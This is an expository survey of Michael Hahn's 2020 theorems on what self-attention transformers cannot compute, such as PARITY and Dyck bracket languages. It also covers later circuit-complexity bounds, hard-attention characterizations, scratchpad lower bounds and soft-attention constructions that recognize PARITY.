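# Responses to Michael Hahn's 2020 results on the limits of self-attention

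## What Hahn proved in 2020, and under which assumptions

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It uses attention, which lets the network gather information from many other positions at once at each position in a text, whereas older recurrent networks read one symbol after another and carry a state along. To study what a transformer can compute in principle, theorists often use formal languages, which are sets of strings with an exact rule for membership. They ask whether any setting of the network's parameters lets it distinguish strings in the set from strings outside it.

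Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gave the first proofs that transformers have limits of this kind. Later papers cite the journal version, which appeared in 2020. The paper has two main theorems, one for a simplified form of attention and a much weaker one for the form that engineers use. Most of the later work starts from the gap between the two theorems.

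### PARITY and nested brackets

In this literature, a model recognizes a language if it gives the right yes-or-no answer on every string of every length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that setting a maximum length would make all languages finite and erase many of the distinctions between them.

Hahn worked with two languages, PARITY and Dyck-2. PARITY is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, so it includes 0110 but not 0111. (Some later papers use an odd number instead, which makes no substantive difference.) A machine with two states recognizes PARITY by switching state at every 1. Dyck-2 is the set of correctly nested strings over two types of brackets, so it includes "([])" but not "([)]". Dyck-k is the same language with k types of brackets.

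PARITY and the Dyck languages represent basic problems in logic and grammar. Evaluating "not not not true" means finding out whether the number of negations is even or odd, so a network that fails at PARITY also fails at evaluating logical formulas. PARITY is also about the simplest regular language (a language that a machine with finitely many states can recognize) that requires counting modulo a number, so a network that fails on it also fails on almost every other such language. The brackets in Dyck languages model nesting, which linguists have long considered essential to syntax. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (one generated by a grammar that allows unbounded nesting) can be obtained from some Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then rewriting the symbols.

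### Soft attention and unique hard attention

The transformer in Hahn's proofs follows the standard design. It turns each of the n input symbols into a vector and combines this with a positional encoding, a vector that marks the symbol's position. The last symbol is always an end marker. The vectors then pass through L layers, each with H attention heads at every position. A head at position i computes a score for every position j from the vectors at i and j, converts the scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of the vectors. A small feedforward network combines these averages with the vector already at position i to produce position i's vector for the next layer. After the last layer, the vector at the end marker determines the probability that the string belongs to the language. L and H do not depend on the input's length.

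Soft attention computes its weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and no weight is ever exactly zero. Unique hard attention gives weight 1 to the position with the highest score and 0 to the others, with ties going to the earliest position. Hahn calls this "hard attention", but other authors have used that name for a model in which tied positions share the weight equally. Studies of trained transformers had found that the most important heads often concentrate on one or a few positions, which gave Hahn an empirical reason to take the simplification seriously.

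### Hard attention: fixing a few inputs blinds the network to most of the rest

Theorem 1 applies to any transformer with unique hard attention and any fraction C strictly between 0 and 1. For each such pair, there is a number c such that, for all sufficiently large input lengths n, some input bits can be fixed so that at least Cn bits remain free and the output depends on at most c of them. The number c may depend on the transformer and on C, but not on n. For example, if C is 0.99 and c is 500, then in a string of a million bits, someone could fix 10,000 so that the output depends on at most 500 of the other 990,000.

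The proof removes the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. In the first layer, a head's query at a given position depends only on that position and whether its bit is 0 or 1, so there are two cases. For each case, the proof ranks all positions by the highest attention score they could receive with either bit. It then fixes the bit at a position near the top of the ranking to the value that gives this highest score. No lower-ranked position can score higher, so the head can attend to only a few positions.

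Doing this separately for all nH heads in the layer could use up the whole string. The hard part is showing that fixing a small share of the bits is enough for all the heads together. Hahn first deals with the bits and positions that affect unusually many heads, where one fix works for many heads at once. He then fixes a small random selection of the remaining bits. The chance that this fails for a given head falls exponentially with the number of candidate positions he allows it, and each head's failure depends on only a bounded number of others. Under these conditions, the Lovász Local Lemma, a standard tool of probability theory, guarantees that at least one selection works for all the heads at once.

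Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of input bits, so the first layer can be treated as a set of small functions that need no attention. Hahn folds these functions into the input and repeats the argument on the second layer. Each round fixes roughly (1 − C^(1/L))n more bits, which for six layers and C = 0.9 is under 2 percent of the string. If each bottom vector depended on c bits before a round, it depends on up to c(2^c·kH + 1) bits after it, where k is the number of candidate positions per head. Because c is in the exponent, this bound grows extremely fast with each layer removed, so for a network of realistic depth the proof guarantees an error only on astronomically long strings.

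Hahn applies this result to both languages in Corollary 2. For PARITY, a long enough string has some free bit that doesn't affect the network's output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

Brackets need more care because a few fixed symbols can make a string unbalanced whatever the rest are. For example, a string that opens with ")" is never balanced. Hahn therefore fixes the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")", and then applies the theorem with C = 0.9. The few further symbols this fixes cannot cancel the opening run of "(", so the free positions in the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. The output depends on only a bounded number of those positions, which rules out Dyck-1, with a single bracket type, and hence Dyck-2.

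The argument does not apply to some languages. A hard-attention transformer can recognize the strings that consist only of 1s, using a head that searches for a 0 and rejecting if it finds one. It can also recognize a run of a's followed by equally many b's, by looking for a symbol in the wrong half. In both cases one well-placed symbol forces rejection, so the symbols fixed by the theorem's restriction may already determine the answer.

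The theorem makes few assumptions. It holds for any activation function, for parameters of any size, and even with unlimited numerical precision, and it does not require the internal states to be vectors.

### Soft attention: one symbol has little influence

For soft attention, Hahn proved a different kind of result. Lemma 5 shows that changing one input symbol other than the last moves the final vector at the last position by at most O(1/n), where n is the input length and the constant depends on the parameters.

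The reason lies in the size of a single attention weight. In a network with fixed parameters and bounded positional encodings, all scores lie between −A and A for some number A. The largest possible weight arises when one position scores A and the other n − 1 score −A, which gives

exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1)·exp(−A)) ≤ exp(2A) / (n − 1).

With A = 2, no position can hold more than about 5.5 percent of a head's attention when n is 1,001, or more than 0.055 percent when n is 100,001. So if the symbol at position i changes, the vector at i may change a lot, but the change reaches every other position multiplied by a weight of order 1/n. In the next layer, each of those other positions averages over one large change with a weight of order 1/n and many changes that are already of order 1/n, so the total is again of order 1/n. The feedforward networks enlarge it by a constant factor at most, so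 it is still of order 1/n after any fixed number of layers.

Hahn's written calculation treats the attention weights as the same for both strings. The weights also change, because the scores depend on the changed vectors, but their total change is of order 1/n, so the lemma still holds. A causal mask, which most language models use, makes more of a difference. It lets each position see only itself and earlier positions, so the third position averages over three symbols, and a change in the first symbol can change it substantially. For this case, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that the influence of one symbol in a network with L layers is at most of order ln^(L−1)(n)/n, which still tends to zero as n grows. Their bound accounts for the change in weights. They also constructed networks that reach the bound up to a constant factor,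 so the logarithmic factor is necessary.

Unlike Theorem 1, the lemma requires the functions applied at each position to be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Layer normalization, which rescales a vector to fixed mean and variance, can violate this requirement. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, therefore restate the O(1/n) bound for transformers without layer normalization.

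### From small influence to low confidence

Theorem 6 applies the lemma to prediction. Hahn measures prediction by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. For PARITY, he considers a random source that may stop after an even number of 1s but never after an odd number. The network reads a prefix and must predict the next symbol or the end. Every prefix has a counterpart that differs in one bit and has the opposite stopping rule. The network's final vectors for the two differ by O(1/n), so a Lipschitz-continuous output gives nearly the same prediction for both. As n grows, the cross-entropy approaches that of a predictor based only on how often each symbol occurs.

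The result for Dyck-2 is weaker, showing only that the cross-entropy stays above the optimum by at least some constant. The probability that a random prefix ends in a closing bracket and still has another bracket open does not vanish as n grows. In that case, the type of the next closing bracket depends on an earlier opening bracket. Changing that bracket from round to square changes the correct answer but barely changes the final vector, so the network can only guess between ")" and "]". Unlike Corollary 2, this argument needs two bracket types and gives no result for Dyck-1.

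Lemma 5 limits a soft-attention transformer's confidence, the distance of its output probability from one half, but not its accuracy. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) explained that such a network might classify every string correctly while giving members a probability just above one half and non-members a probability just below. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5025 has perfect accuracy but a cross-entropy of 0.993 bits per string, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss.

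Hahn knew that he had not proved a limit on soft attention's accuracy, and he explained why. A proof that soft attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would separate two classes of circuits, one of constant depth and one of logarithmic depth. Researchers widely believed these classes to be different, but nobody had proved it when he wrote. His reason holds for Boolean formulas in general but not for PARITY, which constant-depth circuits can compute if they have gates that take a majority vote. Chiang and Cholak later showed that no such limit exists for PARITY by constructing a soft-attention transformer that recognizes it at every length.

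### Sensitivity

Both proofs rely on the fact that small changes in the input can reverse the answer, a property that later authors measured as sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. Average sensitivity, in the definition Hahn and Rofin use, is the mean of this number over all 2^n strings of length n.

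Flipping any bit changes the answer for PARITY, so its average sensitivity is n, the highest possible. MAJORITY is the language of bit strings in which more than half the bits are 1s. For three bits, no single flip changes the answer at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips change it at each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. On long strings, a single flip changes the answer only when the count is nearly tied, and the average grows like the square root of n. For 101 bits it is about 8. FIRST, the language of bit strings that begin with a 1, has average sensitivity 1 because only flipping the first bit changes the answer.

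Lemma 5 does not distinguish among these three. It applies wherever a single symbol can change the answer, so it predicts low confidence on FIRST as much as on PARITY. But under hard attention, FIRST is much easier than PARITY, because a single head can compute FIRST by reading position 1. This is a reason to doubt that the lemma explains which functions are hard for transformers. Hahn and Rofin later wrote that such bounds underpredict what transformers can do, citing experiments in which transformers learn functions like FIRST well.

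### Hahn's caveats and his headline claims

Hahn's 2020 results are asymptotic, meaning that any given transformer does badly on sufficiently long inputs. In the discussion section, Hahn notes that for any maximum length N, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy or cross-entropy on all shorter strings, as long as the number of heads and layers, or the size of the parameters, may grow with N. The parameters can grow slowly. In the formula for a single weight, A has to rise only as fast as half the logarithm of n for one position to keep a constant share of the attention. Hahn concludes that his results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations" of real systems, and suggests that human language may not need unbounded nesting, since people also struggle with deeply embedded clauses.

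The bound of Qiao and colleagues illustrates the first caveat. For a 12-layer network, ln^11(n)/n rises until n reaches about 60,000 and then falls, so at ordinary text lengths the bound gives no reason to expect influence to shrink as a text grows.

Hahn makes bolder claims in the abstract and the conclusion. In the abstract, he writes that self-attention, whether soft or hard, "cannot model periodic finite-state languages" and that it cannot model hierarchy either, except in networks that get more layers or heads as the input gets longer. He omits a further exception that he lists in the discussion, growth in the size of the parameters. In the conclusion, he repeats the claim for both kinds of attention and says self-attention has "quite limited computational power". The theorem does show that unique hard attention "cannot model" these languages. For soft attention, the phrase is true only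 if modeling a language means predicting it with near-optimal cross-entropy, and only for networks that are Lipschitz-continuous throughout. Strobl and colleagues list the same two conditions and observe that Hahn never states the positive criterion that his negative result presupposes.

### Recognition, confidence and learnability

Chiang and Cholak proposed distinguishing whether a network can recognize a language, whether it can do so with low cross-entropy, and whether it can learn to do so. Their examples show that the answers can differ. One of their transformers recognizes PARITY with perfect accuracy but has almost no confidence on long strings. Another has perfect accuracy and high confidence, but training does not produce it. They added that confidence can depend on small details of the architecture and is probably not a very useful measure of what a network can express.

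Hahn's Theorem 1 settles recognition for unique hard attention, and Theorem 6 concerns confidence for soft attention. Neither theorem addresses learnability, meaning whether training from random starting parameters finds a network that does the task. Both cover every possible setting of the parameters, however it was found, so they cannot explain why training would miss a setting that works.

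## Hard attention: circuit bounds and nesting of limited depth

Hahn's Theorem 1 rules out languages one at a time, because each language needs its own argument that fixing a few symbols doesn't determine whether a string belongs to it. Later researchers compared transformers with Boolean circuits, whose limits complexity theorists had studied since the 1980s. The comparison rules out many languages at once and also shows which languages hard attention can recognize.

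### AC0, TC0 and NC1

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that turns n input bits into one output bit. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, recognizing a language requires a family of circuits, one for each input length. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output and corresponds to the running time on a machine with unlimited parallel processors. In the three classes used here, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n.

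- **AC0** has constant depth and uses NOT gates plus AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. For example, a circuit can test whether a string contains two adjacent 1s with one AND gate for each neighboring pair and one OR gate over the results.
- **TC0** also has constant depth but adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. PARITY is an example. For each even k, the circuit tests whether at least k and at most k of the bits are 1, and an OR gate then checks whether any of these exact counts came out true.
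- **NC1** limits AND and OR gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow like the logarithm of n. Suppose each symbol stands for a way of rearranging five cups, and the question is whether the cups end in their original order. A circuit can combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 symbols take ten rounds. The same method works for any finite automaton, because each symbol maps states to states. Every regular language is therefore in NC1.

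Each class contains the one before it. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that PARITY and MAJORITY lie outside AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) point out in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* that nobody knows whether NC1 is strictly larger than TC0.

### Unique hard attention stays within AC0

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention can recognize only languages in AC0. Like Hahn, they put no restrictions on the network's internal functions.

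Their proof uses the fact that a unique-hard-attention head copies one vector instead of mixing several, so they can replace each vector with a record of its origin. Before the first layer, the record lists the symbol, its position and the input length. Each layer keeps the old record and adds the records that its H heads copied, which makes the record H + 1 times as long. In a two-layer network with one head per layer, each final record for a 1,000-symbol bit string has 88 bits, and doubling the input length adds only 8 more.

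Records of this size, proportional to log n, have only polynomially many possible values. A circuit can therefore use a complete lookup table, built from three levels of gates, for each attention score and for the final output. To find the highest score, it compares all pairs of scores in parallel and uses an AND gate to check whether a position's score is the higher one in every comparison. A few more gates break ties and copy the selected record. Each layer of the transformer adds a fixed number of levels, so the circuit's depth doesn't depend on n.

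PARITY and MAJORITY are outside AC0, so this bound excludes them. For Dyck-1, Hao and colleagues used a padding trick much like Hahn's. They took a string of length n, read 0 as "(" and 1 as ")", and added n opening brackets before it and n closing brackets after it. The added opening brackets are enough to match every closing bracket in the original string, so the padded string is balanced exactly when the original has as many 0s as 1s. An AC0 circuit for Dyck-1 could therefore also test whether the two counts are equal, which Furst, Saxe and Sipser had proved impossible for AC0 circuits.

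The AC0 bound covers Hahn's results on PARITY and brackets, but Theorem 1 also rules out some functions that are in AC0. For example, some AC0 circuits count approximately, accepting every string with at least three quarters 1s and rejecting every string with at most one quarter. Even with a tenth of the bits fixed, the output of such a circuit still depends on a large share of the others, so by Theorem 1 hard attention can't compute the same function.

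### Which regular languages hard attention recognizes

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, characterized exactly which languages one variant of hard-attention transformer recognizes. Their transformers have no positional encodings and get information about order only from strict masks, which let each position attend only to the positions before it, or only to those after it.

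A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols and the empty string using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator for unlimited repetition. For example, the language (ab)*, which consists of the empty string, ab, abab and so on, is star-free even though it is usually written with a star. This is because it can also be described as the strings that do not begin with b, do not end in a, and contain neither aa nor bb.

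The proof uses linear temporal logic, which defines the same languages. In this logic, "p since q" is true at a position if q was true at some earlier position and p has been true at every position in between. One head can compute this by attending to the nearest earlier position where q is true or p is false, and checking whether q is true there. In the other direction, the vectors in such a network have only finitely many possible values, so logical formulas can describe everything it computes. The result requires strict masks. If every position can also attend to itself, the network cannot distinguish ab from aab, so it cannot recognize (ab)*.

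This work makes it possible to check Hahn's claim that self-attention "cannot model periodic finite-state languages". By "periodic" he means regular but not star-free. One such language is (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length, because recognizing it requires counting modulo 2. But the last symbol's position gives the length, so a positional encoding that alternates between +1 and −1 shows whether the length is even. If the alphabet has other letters, one head can check for them. Hahn's model allows such positional encodings, so his claim is too broad even for hard attention.

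He states it correctly in a footnote, where he writes that a network unable to compute PARITY also fails on every regular language whose "syntactic morphism is not quasi-aperiodic". Each string acts on the language's smallest automaton by moving every state to some state. The language is quasi-aperiodic if, for every length, the actions of the strings of that length contain no group with more than one element. A group here is a set of actions closed under composition in which every action can be undone. In PARITY's automaton, the symbol 0 leaves both states in place and 1 swaps them, and these two actions form a group. For (aa)*, each length has only one string of a's, so no such group appears.

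The quasi-aperiodic regular languages are exactly the regular languages in AC0. Yang and colleagues proved that their masked transformers recognize exactly these languages when given sine and cosine positional encodings with rational frequencies, which repeat after a fixed number of positions. Hahn's footnote is therefore correct about which regular languages hard-attention transformers can recognize.

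### What changes when heads can average

Averaging hard attention differs from unique hard attention only when several positions tie for the highest score, but this is enough to compute MAJORITY, which is outside AC0. If all positions tie, a head returns the average of all n vectors, which can encode the share of 1s in the string. Comparing this share with one half decides MAJORITY. Merrill and colleagues, who call this kind of attention saturated, also found that one-layer transformers could learn MAJORITY and generalize to longer strings, and did best without positional encodings.

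The power of averaging depends on how the network stores numbers. Merrill and colleagues showed that with exact fractions, one layer can recognize every language, including uncomputable ones. In their construction, a 1 at position i becomes one divided by the i-th prime, and a head adds these fractions. For the string 101, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, so the 1s are at positions 1 and 3. A single vector now contains the whole string, and in this model the next function can give any yes-or-no answer about it.

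They considered this unrealistic and switched to floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two. Every value then fits in a number of bits proportional to log n. Threshold circuits can add n such values in constant depth, so the transformer can recognize only languages in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the TC0 bound to transformers whose numbers have on the order of log n bits for inputs of length n, without requiring hard attention. They consider this assumption realistic because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number and read thousands of symbols. Their circuits are also uniform, meaning that one program with little memory can produce the circuit for any input length. Without such a program, circuit families can solve even uncomputable problems. Like Hahn's results, the bound concerns sufficiently long inputs. It covers a single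 pass through the network, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

TC0 contains both of Hahn's test languages, PARITY and Dyck-k. For Dyck-k, a threshold circuit can count brackets to find the nesting depth at every position in parallel. It then checks that the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero, and that each closing bracket has the same type as the nearest earlier opening bracket on its level. Circuit bounds therefore don't imply that a transformer with averaging or soft attention must fail on either language. They also don't prove that one succeeds, which requires a construction like Chiang and Cholak's for PARITY.

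### Can transformers emulate every finite automaton?

Hahn also concludes that self-attention cannot emulate stacks or finite automata in general. His PARITY result is enough to prove the claim about automata for unique hard attention. Whether that claim holds for the transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal studied depends on whether TC0 equals NC1.

The five-cup problem is a regular language, and it is as hard as any problem in NC1. If constant-depth threshold circuits (the class TC0) could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with log-precision numbers can solve the cup problem at every length, and Hahn's claim about automata is true for these models too. If the classes are equal, TC0 contains every regular language, and the circuit bound excludes none of them.

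Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ, but this was still unproven in 2026. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation as unproven and listed problems like the cup example as candidates for proving it. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC0 "a central open problem", and a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would supply such a bound. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a different separation, VP ≠ VNP, but it doesn't settle the question about threshold circuits. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply to compute polynomials, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

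### Brackets nested to a limited depth

Hard attention cannot recognize Dyck-k, but it can recognize Dyck-(k,D), the set of Dyck-k strings nested at most D levels deep. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, constructed a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognizes Dyck-(k,D).

In each of the first D layers, one attention head finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the left of every bracket, and another finds the nearest to the right. The left-looking head gives position j the score j/n and subtracts 1 if the bracket there is already matched. Matched brackets then score zero or less, so the head selects the nearest unmatched one. If the head looking right from an opening bracket finds a closing bracket of the same type, the network marks the opening bracket as matched. If it finds a closing bracket of a different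 type, the network marks an error. The network checks closing brackets the same way, using the left-looking head.

Take the string "([]())" with D = 2:

1. In layer 1, "[" and "]" find each other, as do the inner "(" and ")". The first "(" finds "[", which is also an opening bracket, so nothing changes there.
2. In layer 2, the heads skip the four matched brackets, so the first "(" and the last ")" find each other.
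3. In layer 3, a head searches for an error or an unmatched bracket. It finds neither, and the network accepts.

Given "([)]", the network pairs "[" with ")" in layer 1 and marks an error. Because "((()))" is three levels deep, its outermost pair is still unmatched after two layers, and the network correctly rejects the string.

This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, because his argument for brackets starts by fixing the first 0.2n symbols to "(". For D = 10 and n = 100, the string then begins with 20 opening brackets and is already too deep, so the network can ignore the remaining symbols and still be right. Hahn had suggested that human language might need only limited nesting, and Yao and colleagues cite evidence that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep.

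Yao and colleagues also claimed in 2021 that any hard-attention network for Dyck-(k,2) needs numerical precision that grows with log n. Yang and colleagues showed that this was wrong by recognizing one-type brackets of depth two without positional encodings, using vectors with a fixed number of possible values. They noted that their method extends to k types and depth D. One of the 2021 paper's authors confirmed to them that a lemma behind the claim was false.

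### A two-layer generator and its experiments

The second construction by Yao and colleagues uses soft attention and only two layers, whatever the depth limit. It generates the language, meaning that it gives every allowed next symbol a probability at or above a fixed threshold and every forbidden symbol a probability below it.

The first layer averages over all symbols so far, counting an opening bracket as +1 and a closing bracket as −1. If the depth after i symbols is d, the average is d/i, which is 1/3 for the prefix "([]". Layer normalization and the feedforward network then turn this number into a direction in the plane, with angle arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)), which depends on the depth but not on i. The second layer uses this direction to find the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In "([]", that is the "(", so the next symbol may be ")" but not "]". An opening bracket may also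 follow if the depth limit allows it.

Removing the factor 1/i can enlarge small differences by a factor of order n. Layer normalization makes this possible, so Hahn's Lemma 5, which requires Lipschitz-continuous functions, does not apply to the network. However, the paper describes the second-layer head as a hard-attention head. The scores of two brackets at the same depth may differ by only 1/n, so a softmax head would need much larger scores on longer inputs to pick out the right one.

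To see whether training could find a working network, they trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10) with strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. They measured how often the network predicted closing brackets correctly. With two or more layers, all three kinds of positional encoding gave near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On longer strings, accuracy stayed near-perfect only with the encoding that represents each position as a single number proportional to it. Standard sine and cosine encodings and learned encodings did worse.

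They then tested 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. Two-layer transformers with the single-number encoding reached more than 99.9 percent accuracy at the training lengths and more than 94 percent on strings up to twice as long. LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, stayed below 80 percent on the three hardest languages when both kinds of network had at most 50 numbers of memory per symbol and layer. The experiments show that transformers can learn limited nesting and apply it to longer strings, but predicting the next symbol at these lengths is a weaker test than recognizing the language at every length.

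### How many written steps PARITY needs

A model can get around the limits of a single pass by using a scratchpad, where it writes intermediate steps and reads them before answering. For PARITY, it can write the parity of each prefix, from shortest to longest, using 1 for odd and 0 for even. For 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, but a string of N bits takes N steps.

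Amiri, Huang and colleagues, including Hahn, asked in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) whether a shorter scratchpad could work. They returned to Hahn's method of fixing input bits and proved that, under unique hard attention, the number of steps for PARITY must grow at least in proportion to N. The prefix method is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

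The input determines which position a head reads, so a single head can recognize the strings of all 1s without a scratchpad, even though it reads only one position at a time.

The proof first fixes a small share of the input so that each vector computed from it depends on at most c of the remaining bits. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing at most c·H·L more bits per written symbol then determines the whole scratchpad and the answer. If the number of steps grew more slowly than N, most input bits would still be free, but the answer to PARITY is undetermined while even one bit is free.

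The result guarantees only about N/(c·H·L) steps, and c can be enormous, as in Theorem 1, so it gives little information about the exact number of steps at practical lengths. In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that transformers still succeeded when they wrote only about every third prefix parity, but not when they skipped many more.

They also proved that a hard-attention transformer needs no scratchpad for regular languages in AC0, but that for all other regular languages the number of steps must grow at least linearly with the input length N. The content of the steps also matters. If the model writes only dots before its answer, PARITY requires more dots than any polynomial in N, and in the experiments dots did not increase the input lengths that transformers could learn.

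None of these lower bounds applies to soft attention, where Chiang and Cholak's network recognizes PARITY without a scratchpad. Amiri and colleagues therefore left open whether some other model of transformers allows much shorter scratchpads that transformers can learn in training.

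## Soft attention: computing PARITY exactly and with confidence

Chiang and Cholak built their PARITY transformer on averaging, which unique hard attention cannot do. It has two layers and works at every length.

### The two-layer construction

Their network places a marker at position 0, in front of the string, and takes its answer from the marker's final vector. The length n includes the marker, so a string of nine bits has n = 10. The positional encoding of position i consists of i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Chiang and Cholak's version of PARITY accepts a string when k, the number of 1s, is odd.

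1. In the first layer, one head gives all n positions equal weight. It returns k/n, the average of the bits, and 1/n, the average of a number that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere.
2. The feedforward network then computes [max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1)]/n at each position i. This is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. In the second layer, two heads at the marker average these marks. One head favors odd positions and the other favors even positions, in both cases by a factor of exp(2c), where c is any positive constant. The network subtracts the even-favoring head's average from the odd-favoring head's average. The result is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

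For the string 01101, n is 6 and k is 3. With c = 1, the odd-favoring head gives position 3 a weight of 0.294, and the even-favoring head gives it 0.040. The difference between these weights, multiplied by the mark of 1/6 at that position, gives a final score of about 0.042, which the output layer turns into a probability of 0.511. If a string has no 1s, the mark falls on the marker's position, 0, and the network rejects the string because 0 is even.

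The construction adapts a feedforward network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in 1986. That network uses a separate hidden unit to compare k with each number from 1 to n, so longer strings need a larger network. The transformer instead makes one comparison at each position, so the number of comparisons grows automatically with the length of the string.

### Perfect accuracy with almost no confidence

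When n is even, the two heads' weights on position k differ by 2·tanh(c)/n. Multiplying by the mark 1/n gives the final score:

s = (−1)^(k+1) · 2·tanh(c)/n²

When n is odd, there is one more even position than odd. This makes the formula more complicated, but the sign is still right.

With c = 1 and n = 10, the score is ±0.015. The probability of the correct answer is about 0.504, and the cross-entropy is 0.989 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. At n = 100, the cross-entropy is 0.9999 bits. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, while the cross-entropy approached 1 bit as the strings grew.

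This is consistent with Hahn's Lemma 5, which limits the influence of a single symbol to order 1/n. In this construction the influence is smaller by a further factor of n, because the mark is only 1/n and each head then spreads its attention over n positions. Larger parameters only postpone the problem to longer inputs. If the output layer multiplies the score by 10,000, the correct answer has a probability of 0.82 at n = 100 but only 0.504 at n = 1,000.

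### Layer normalization restores confidence if epsilon is zero

Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the square root of the variance plus epsilon. The original definition had no epsilon. Chiang and Cholak state in Proposition 2 that if a transformer with epsilon = 0 recognizes a language, another such transformer recognizes it with cross-entropy as small as desired at every length.

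The proof adds one layer at the end. Its feedforward network sets all but two entries of the vector to zero, and those two hold the score s and −s. The mean is then zero, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the two entries into plus and minus √(d/2), where d is the number of entries. With 18 entries, scores of 0.015 and 0.00000015 both become 3. The output layer multiplies this by a constant, and a constant that turns 3 into about 4.6 is enough to give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on every string.

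The earlier layers also need a small change, because subtracting the mean could destroy the information they hold. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, which keeps the mean at zero. Normalization then only rescales the vectors, which doesn't change the sign of the score.

In practice, epsilon is always positive, to prevent division by zero. With d entries, the score becomes s/√(2s²/d + epsilon). Once s² is much smaller than epsilon, this is roughly s/√epsilon, so normalization multiplies the score by a constant, which is about 316 for epsilon = 10^(−5), the value in Chiang and Cholak's training runs. A fixed factor cannot compensate for a score that shrinks like 1/n². Layer normalization is also Lipschitz-continuous again, so Lemma 5 applies. In their tests, a positive epsilon lowered the cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy still rose toward 1 bit on longer strings.

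### The four conditions of Lemma 5

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) restates Lemma 5 with four conditions: the network uses standard soft attention, the number and values of its parameters do not depend on the input length n, the operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, and the positional encodings are bounded. A network that meets all four can still recognize PARITY, but only a network that violates at least one can keep a fixed gap between its outputs for accepted and rejected strings.

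The gap also matters for building larger networks. If one part of a network outputs two values that differ by only 1/n, a later part that requires a clear 0 or 1 cannot use them.

Researchers have dropped each of the four assumptions. Setting epsilon = 0 in layer normalization removes Lipschitz continuity. Temperature scaling changes soft attention by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with n before the softmax. Some constructions round off the small errors of soft attention, but this requires a network whose size depends on n. Other constructions let the entries of the positional encoding grow without limit.

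Yang, Strobl and colleagues prove that soft attention can evaluate a family of logical formulas with a fixed gap, including "the number of 1s is odd". Their method is a table lookup. Uniform attention first computes k/n at the last position, where k is the number of 1s. A second head gives each position j the score 3(2kj − j²)/n, which is highest at j = k. The network can compute this score as a dot product because the last position holds k/n and 1/n, while position j has j and j² in its encoding.

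The scores of neighboring positions differ too little for softmax to separate them, so the network multiplies all scores by n. Position k's score then exceeds its neighbors' scores by 3, and position k receives at least about 91 percent of the attention, however long the string is. The head retrieves whether position k is odd, and a feedforward network rounds the result to exactly 0 or 1. A separate test handles strings without 1s.

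The factor n can come from temperature scaling or from entries like j²n in the encoding. Both versions depend on n and need unbounded encodings, since even the one with temperature scaling uses j².

### Encodings that are the same at every length

A practical drawback of Chiang and Cholak's fraction i/n is that the encoding of every position changes with the input length. In *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) constructed a three-layer transformer whose encoding depends only on the position. It uses neither masks nor layer normalization.

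The network still needs to compute functions of n, such as ln n. To supply f(n) for any function f, the encoding gives position i the number i·f(i) − (i−1)·f(i−1). These numbers sum to n·f(n) because all the other terms cancel, so a head with equal weights, which averages them, returns f(n).

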